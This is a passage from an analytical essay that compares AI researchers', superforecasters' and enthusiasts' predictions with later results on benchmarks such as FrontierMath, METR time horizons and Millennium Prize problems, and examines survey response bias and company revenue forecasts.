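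The school history essay was a closer case. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of reaching this milestone by 2023. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had not yet reached it but thought GPT-4, which came out the next month, would. Any forecast in the 2023 survey had to fall after October, so the predicted date moved later just as AI was reaching the standard.

The forecast for poker also moved later. In 2016 researchers expected AI to win the World Series of Poker by 2019. The new forecast had to be after October 2023, even though Levermore counted the milestone as met. A later date in the 2023 survey could therefore mean either that AI had fallen behind schedule or that it had finished the task years before.

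AI did miss some of the forecast dates. In 2016, researchers gave it an even chance of folding laundry by late 2021, and at least an even chance of beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training by the same date. No lab had publicly done either by February 2023, and the 2023 respondents again expected both within ten years. The forecasts had slipped by at least about two years. Angry Birds and StarCraft were also overdue. The later surveys therefore repeat the pattern of 2016, when researchers expected progress too late on language tasks and too early on games and robots.

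Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. On average, they moved one year earlier. The surveys were fourteen months apart, so the average expected wait shrank by about 2.2 years, and researchers clearly responded to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the 11 dates had to move later, because a task that the 2022 respondents expected in early 2023 could only get a later date in the next survey.

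Several of the new forecasts are not yet due. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance, by 2028, of building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that AI systems in 2028 would correctly explain the reasons for their own choices.

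### The mathematics milestone

The 2023 respondents put even odds more than ten years away for only a few tasks. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the number as four in one sentence and then lists six.)

| Task | Years until even odds | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
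| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

Researchers thought the hardest of all 39 tasks was solving famous open problems in mathematics. They expected a robot electrician ten years sooner.

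According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median estimate for this milestone in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. AI Impacts uses almost identical questions in every round, so the 2024 respondents were presumably answering the same question about "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics". The change from 2050 a year earlier may be noise or the result of combining the answers differently. Either way, another year of progress had not led researchers to expect a solution sooner.

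In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem of whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove a second Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer has checked the proof. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

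*AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a plan for Dutch mathematics, also lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture among the long-standing problems resolved with AI's help. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years, but the first solution came in less than two. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year. A solution in September 2026 therefore suggests that the task was already feasible around September 2025, nine months after the researchers answered.

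A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 29 years, the probability of a solution within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/29)

For the 21 months that it actually took, this gives a 4% chance. Most people would probably expect the yearly chance to start low and rise as AI improves, which would lower the figure. But a few respondents who expected very fast progress could have raised the average. About 4% is a reasonable guess, which makes this a bad miss, though researchers hadn't ruled it out.

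A respondent who was imagining a machine working entirely alone might not count the Riemann proof, because people helped with it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Even by that standard, the forecast of 2054 would be right only if AI took another 28 years to do without that help.

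The forecast of 2045 for publishable theorems looks almost as bad. Brune and van Erven write that AI now helps to produce research-level proofs at a pace and cost that would have seemed implausible a few years ago. Respondents were forecasting what the best-resourced labs in the world could do, yet VentureBeat describes a 16-year-old who solved open problems in combinatorics with an AI system that she ran from her laptop.

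Hardly anyone else predicted this. Todd, who follows AI closely and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. The formula above, with the researchers' median of 2054, gives the same probability. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of optimistic claims about AI, called the prediction "pure fantasy". But one correct prediction, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence of how well technology executives forecast in general.

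### Whether the survey reached the wrong people

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If they expected faster progress than the respondents did, the survey would make the field look more mistaken than it was.

AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate as ordinary. It cites a review of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Rates were lower for surveys with longer invitation lists, at around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

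Some critics have also claimed that many respondents skipped questions or gave up partway. AI Impacts replies that these critics have misunderstood the design. The organisers showed most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that the survey could cover more topics, which is why most questions have far fewer answers than there were respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

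The most common suspicion is that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply. The 2022 survey carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. In the discussion of *2022 ai expert survey results*, a reader asked whether the logo had affected who took part, and was told that there were probably no data on selection bias. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has since provided some. She sent the 2022 invitation with several combinations of logos and with none, and the combinations all got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation too.

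Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably reply more often, but argues there are too few to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and not all of those work on safety.

People who worry about advanced AI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. If the survey included too many of them, the typical researcher's dates for the milestones were even later and less accurate than the published ones. The same would be true if such surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, a concern that Sarma and colleagues raise.

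One known response bias did make the average forecast later. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. If 40% of the researchers invited had studied in Asia, they would make up about 34% of the respondents. Correcting for this would make the average date about 0.7 years earlier, which is too little to explain an error of nearly three decades.

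Little is known about why people declined. In 2024 the organisers invited tens of thousands of non-respondents to give their reasons, and only 12 did. Two of them expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and wanted to prevent that. These answers suggest that some people who dislike warnings about advanced AI avoid the survey, but two answers are too few to estimate how many.

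### Why the dates were so late

Researchers may not have known what AI could already do. Most of them specialise in one part of the field, and a person who works on computer vision has no particular reason to test a language model on history essays. Most of the 2023 respondents said that progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it, yet many seem to have had a modest view of language models. In the same survey, seven months after GPT-4 was released, nearly one in five respondents did not think it likely that even some of the best systems of 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics.

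Changes in the forecasts also suggest that researchers reacted to famous products more than they anticipated them. Their date for human-level AI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's release.

The mathematics forecast is different, because better knowledge of existing systems would not have been enough to correct it. In December 2024, no AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd recalls that even in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would continue. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. A well-informed researcher could have shared these doubts and given a date decades away.

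Respondents' haste probably made the error worse, since the four tasks alone required 12 numbers in a survey that took about 15 minutes. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions", and AI Impacts itself lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's limitations. Grace adds that respondents disagree so widely on many questions that most of them must be far from the truth.

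Careless answers err in both directions, though, and averaging over hundreds of people removes much of the scatter. Haste could explain the late forecasts only if it pushed people towards late dates, and the form of the questions may have done this. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, the shortest usually ten years, so they never had to consider whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem within two years. That probability came from a curve fitted to their answers.

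The other half named the number of years themselves, and their dates for human-level AI were only half as far away. Halving everyone's predicted wait for the mathematics milestone would still have put the forecast at about 2039.

People who answer quickly also tend to rely on a problem's reputation, and few problems are reputed to be harder than the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving such problems would be "the time to panic", a sign that machines had become dangerously capable. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought similarly, since their date for this milestone was three years later than their date for machines that do every task better than human workers. When the organisers asked for an occupation that would be among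 the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical" work.

A strict reading of the tasks could explain some of the dates for language. A researcher might have known that ChatGPT could write a history essay but doubted that it would earn high grades, as the teacher who marked one did. Another might have wanted Python code that worked every time. If so, the researchers applied a higher standard than Levermore did, and their dates for essays and code show less ignorance than they seem to. Strictness explains much less about the dates for mathematics, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets about as high a standard as anyone could have had in mind.

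## The expert panel begun in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP includes superforecasters, who answer the same questions as experts and members of the public. The institute publishes the rules for settling each question in advance. Some of the forecasts can already be checked, and every group greatly underestimated progress on the hardest benchmarks.

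### How the panel works

The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists give a probability for an event, and usually a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for a quantity such as a benchmark score. They see background information and the current value, if there is one, and they write down their reasons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 47% of superforecasters' explanations are longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts' explanations.

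The computer scientists are the group most like the machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's claim, but they come from the top of the field. The institute drew its list from the most-cited authors in AI and researchers who wrote the best-rated papers at leading conferences. Of the 76 who joined, 41 are professors and ten are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. They have a median of 7,100 citations, while respondents to the first ESPAI survey averaged about 2,700.

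Of the 719 people on that list, 61 completed a survey. The total of 76 includes people who joined by other routes. Among experts of all kinds, 28% of those who answered had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. The institute corrected for this by giving people with such ties less weight, which hardly changed the overall results.

Computer scientists seem to have expected much the same future as the other experts. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them, or 8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Contrary to a common belief, economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the AI industry.

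The experts' median is therefore a fair but inexact guide to what the computer scientists expected. They could have expected slightly faster or slower progress than the other experts, because with roughly 60 to 120 people in each group, the test would usually miss a difference as small as the average gap between experts and superforecasters.

### Forecasts and results

The table compares the median forecasts with the best results so far. The 2026 figures for FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, are midpoints between the forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, the two dates the institute asked about.

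| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (midpoint) | 43% | Similar to experts | 32.5% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% | Below 23% | Below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

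### FrontierMath

When the panel answered in the summer of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The question covered the first three tiers of problems, which range from very strong undergraduate level to specialist level.

The first result was a score of 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This was higher than most experts had guessed but still within their range, since the median expert had given a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%. The public did worse, because its median member had given only a 25% chance to a score above 35%.

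Todd reports that the score had reached 94% nine months later, by September 2026. The median expert had given a 25% chance that it would exceed 93% at the end of 2030, more than four years after AI passed that level. Only 23% of experts, and 6% of the public, had expected the score to reach 90% by then.

In their written reasons, panelists with low forecasts often argued that the fastest progress was over and scores would soon level off. Some thought language models lacked the creativity for advanced mathematics, or that there was too little good mathematical text to train them on. Others doubted that AI companies cared enough about mathematics to keep working on it. Panelists with high forecasts pointed to the steady rise in scores and to the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They thought these models were likely to improve quickly.

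The optimists were right about the direction of progress, but some still underestimated its speed. One noted that the best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and concluded that FrontierMath scores might similarly reach 70% to 80% or more by 2028. It was sensible to reason from past progress, which forecasters had neglected to do in 2021, but AI reached that range more than a year sooner.

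Todd, one of the panelists, attributes his low forecasts partly to not fully appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Between April and December 2025 the best score rose from 19% to 40.7%. Adding the same number of points over the next eight and a half months gives 62% in mid-September 2026, while multiplying by the same factor gives 87%. The actual score was closer to 87%. Multiplying can't work for long, because no score can pass 100%, but it works well while a score is low, which is when people tend to make their forecasts.

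His other reason was that he doubted whether the recent acceleration would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which made his forecasts too low because the faster trend continued.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI systems would achieve on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

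Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, which he describes as well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. He reports that AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, so superforecasters and the public, as well as the experts, badly underestimated progress.

These percentages are based on very few problems. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time and GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Each problem accounts for nearly seven percentage points. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems solved by the end of 2026, and their 33% to five by 2030. Todd's 53% would be eight, if it comes from a set of the same size. The reader added that the four leading models had each solved one problem when the survey opened, three different problems in all. The increase from three to five is smaller than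 the change from 7% to 33% suggests.

The set of problems also changes over time, so a later model may score lower on a newer set. The forecasts are still too low, because the question resolves to the best score reached, which will be 33% or higher. But since the set changes, the size of the error is a poor measure of how much AI programming had improved in a few weeks.

### Time horizons, and a change in the order

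METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress on a scale with no maximum. It gives the systems software tasks and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the panel forecast this measure. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

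The public's forecast for December was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were less than half an hour above the level already reached, with more than seven months left. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts will have been too low by nearly half.

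The institute also asked when a system would first have an 80% horizon of at least eight hours, about a working day. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The groups were in a different order in the XPT.

Both of the earlier dates imply that progress was about to slow sharply. The experts expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which would require it to double about every seven months. Reaching eight hours would take another one and a quarter doublings, but the experts expected this to take until 2030, or roughly three years per doubling. The superforecasters' figures imply about a year and a half per doubling. Panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking that their answers were consistent.

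One panelist wrote in the summer of 2025 that METR's results implied a four- to tenfold improvement every year, and the institute thought the true rate was probably in that range. At a fourfold yearly improvement, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours around January 2027.

The superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's long-run importance more than the experts did. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The institute counted only people who answered both times, so the shift did not come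 from sceptics dropping out. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than experts for artificial general intelligence.

Similarly, the superforecasters raised their very low first forecasts for MATH during the XPT. Superforecasters may start behind on AI because they follow the field less closely, and catch up because they are used to revising their opinions. One eight-hour question is weak evidence that they have overtaken the experts, and the six-minute difference in the forecasts for December is too small to be meaningful.

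### Revenue and use at work

Todd also compares forecasts of AI companies' revenue. The superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (their current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had passed $100 billion by July.

Even people known for expecting very fast progress underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, the only one of his forecasts that he thinks may have been too optimistic.

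Revenue depends on prices and on how many businesses buy AI, as well as on what AI can do. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's abilities could still have misjudged how quickly customers would pay for them.

The panelists also appear to have underestimated the share of work done with AI, though they may have overestimated its growth. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The institute had told them that the share was 2% in November 2024, so they expected it to double. The 2% came from an early draft of an economics paper, and a later draft gave a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with the later draft, the share rose by only about 40%, and the forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low.

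### The Millennium Prize question

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 63 computer scientists who took part gave answers much like everyone else's. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates for 2030 differed by 0.1 percentage points.

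Although the groups' forecasts were similar, people within each group disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less.

AI first solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about a year after the survey, but the forecasts for 2027 will probably still score well. To count, a solution must satisfy the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. Nothing published in late 2026 can meet those conditions by the end of 2027. If the question resolves as "no", the median expert's forecast of 10% will earn a Brier score of 0.01, which is close to perfect.

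Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave 2% for 2027, noticed the rule and used it. Many of the experts probably didn't notice it, because anyone who applied it in September 2025 should have given a figure near zero. Their 10% is better read as a rough estimate of whether AI would find a solution by then. That estimate was too low, although a one-in-ten event is not extremely surprising.

The 2030 forecast is harder to judge. A solution published at the end of 2026 would complete its two-year wait in time. However, in the only case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. Some panelists with low forecasts mentioned this delay, and it could make their forecasts correct even if they underestimated AI progress.

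A straight line between the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037, much earlier than the median of about 2054 that ESPAI's respondents gave in December 2024. The two questions differ. LEAP's also counts substantial help from AI, which makes a "yes" more likely, but it requires approval by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which delays a "yes". AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad between the two surveys. Even so, the 17-year gap suggests that a different selection of experts, with more time and a reward for accuracy, can give a very different picture of what experts believe.

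Much of the panel's disagreement was about whether to believe a claim by Google DeepMind. In January 2025 its head, Demis Hassabis, said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so in a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. Panelists with high forecasts often treated his statement as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

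Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, double the panel's median. He had considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating and decided he probably wasn't. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about two months after the period Hassabis had named, though the AI belonged to OpenAI.

### Todd's ranking of the groups

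In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including LEAP's, and ranked the groups that made them. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

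Todd was a panelist himself and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He is not a neutral judge, since a finding that AI was not overhyped supports his earlier view. He is open about his errors, though, and counts three of his forecasts as within his ranges and two as much too slow.

He may even have overstated his error. He gives his forecast for FrontierMath as 32% by the end of 2026, but the institute asked for forecasts of the score at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If the 32% was for the start of 2026, he was nine points too low instead of more than sixty.

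LEAP's figures support what he says about the public. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts with a clear direction, and more in 21%. The public's forecasts for FrontierMath and time horizons were further from the results than those of either of the other groups.

The panel's results are much weaker evidence than the XPT's that experts predict AI progress better than superforecasters. The institute could not distinguish the two groups on 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. On the questions that can be checked so far, the two groups were about equally wrong on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem, and superforecasters were very slightly more accurate on time horizons. The best evidence that superforecasters are less accurate is still the XPT, in which experts made better forecasts on all four AI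 outcomes.

In LEAP's first surveys, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about self-driving cars, and the question hasn't been settled. The median expert expected them to provide 7% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 2% and 8%. Self-driving cars provided an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland, whose own 2027 forecast of 2.2% was close to the superforecasters', thought the experts were giving too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding from city to city.

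The timing of Todd's review also makes forecasters look slower than they may have been. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as AI passes the predicted score, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Checking forecasts before their deadlines will therefore turn up many that were too low and hardly any that were too high. Only the forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this bias, and the panel's errors on those were modest: about ten points on FrontierMath for the experts, and less than two points on AI's share of work. The bias can't explain the later result on FrontierMath, however, since a score of 94% will still be far above the forecasts when their deadlines arrive.

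Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The median expert on the panel predicted that white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Those who expected AI to change the world slowly may have misjudged its capabilities but correctly predicted how quickly they would have wider effects.

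His verdict on company leaders is the hardest to test, because they did not answer LEAP's questions. They made public statements, usually without probabilities, and many of their predictions' deadlines have not passed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence to arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029.

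Some of the predictions whose deadlines have passed were wrong. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Four months after that date, the best AI system could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks took an expert an hour and a half or less. One LEAP expert cited another missed deadline, calling Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud".

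Company leaders have an advantage because they see unreleased systems, but they also raise money by describing a bright future for their products. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid. Todd's rule of thumb fits Hassabis's remark about mathematics well and Musk's badly, so how accurate the leaders look depends on which statements one scores.

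## Open crowds that follow AI closely

Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, but hundreds of people who follow AI as a job or a hobby have submitted forecasts that include them. These people were not selected as a sample of researchers or for their forecasting records. The largest collections of their forecasts come from a survey by the website AI Digest and from Metaculus.

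### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest asked its readers and followers on X to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Eli Lifland, whose forecast for MATH in the Hypermind contest had been far off, helped run the survey and decided how its questions resolved.

According to Epoch AI, 73% of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half expected HLMI by 2030, although AI Digest asked only about "cognitive" tasks, a less demanding standard than ESPAI's. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

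Four of the benchmarks were new to forecasting contests. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple office work on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The survey also covered FrontierMath, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem.

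| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that included the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
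| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Despite its high expectations, the crowd forecast too high a score on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents reasonably argued that companies were competing hard for the top score and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. But the many models Epoch AI has tested on the benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems, and the median forecast was that a single system would solve more than that.

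The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The survey also contributed to the error by giving the best existing score as 35%. The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

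Two of the results are inexact. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had published scores for two rival models that might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the December score and the forecast refer to somewhat different tests.

### What OpenAI's o3 did to the forecasts

OpenAI announced a new model, o3, in December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. The company reported that o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people answered the survey before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

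The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but only because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. People who answered before the announcement gave a median of roughly 11%, about 30 points too low, and AI passed that level before the forecast year began. People who answered afterwards gave a median of roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. The combined median was near 40% because about twice as many people answered after the announcement as before it. If everyone had answered in the first three weeks, the survey would have been another case of forecasters badly underestimating AI at mathematics.

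A researcher at Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, made the same mistake as the later group. In May 2025 he expected the best score to pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He later concluded that he had given too much weight to o3's sudden jump. MATH's creators had expected too little progress on their own benchmark, so knowing a test well doesn't seem to bias forecasts in one direction.

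The starting figure was also too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the question, gave o3 no more than about 19%. LEAP's experts started from 19% and expected 31%. The AI Digest respondents who had seen o3 started from the higher figure, and their forecast was about as far above the result as the LEAP experts' forecast was below it. The open crowd's 40% is therefore poor evidence that enthusiasts forecast better than experts.

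The o3 announcement also affected individual rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before the announcement. Ajeya Cotra, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, answered a week before it and still came third. Cotra's forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. The average score was −0.014 for the early group and 0.059 for the late group, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

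The crowd was about right on benchmarks, and its median date for HLMI was 2030. Its accuracy doesn't favor 2030 over a later date, because people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, remarks that it would be a naive reading of the results to conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030.

People who make similar forecasts of benchmark scores can still disagree about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much closer they think rising scores bring it, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that.

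There is some evidence that the fastest expectations for AI progress in 2025 were too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The group's staff still did well in the survey, with Jonas Vollmer 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th of 413. Their worst errors were overestimates of progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

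### Revenue, danger and public concern

The crowd did worse on questions about AI's effects. Its revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges included the result.

As on Cybench, an outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the combined figure was probably about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The rest of the gap is forecasting error, because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

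Cotra predicted $17 billion and at first blamed misreading annualised revenue as the year's total. But Cotra probably got that number by multiplying the survey's starting figure, in which case the misreading made no difference. Few of the other respondents who explained their forecasts seem to have made the same mistake.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three happened. The Brier score for these medians is

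(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

This is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and the weapons question accounts for most of the error. Many respondents doubted that a model could give much useful help to someone with only basic training in biology. The question was also hard to settle because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. AI Digest announced the following month that the question would have no valid answer, but the organisers had counted it as a "yes" by the time Epoch AI wrote up the results. Without this question, the score improves to 0.14.

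By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to be about three times what it was. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much other people think about it.

### Metaculus's record

The AI Digest survey covers a single year, while Metaculus has a longer record. Steinhardt judged Metaculus's forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2023 slightly better than his own, but those forecasts make its overall record look better than it is.

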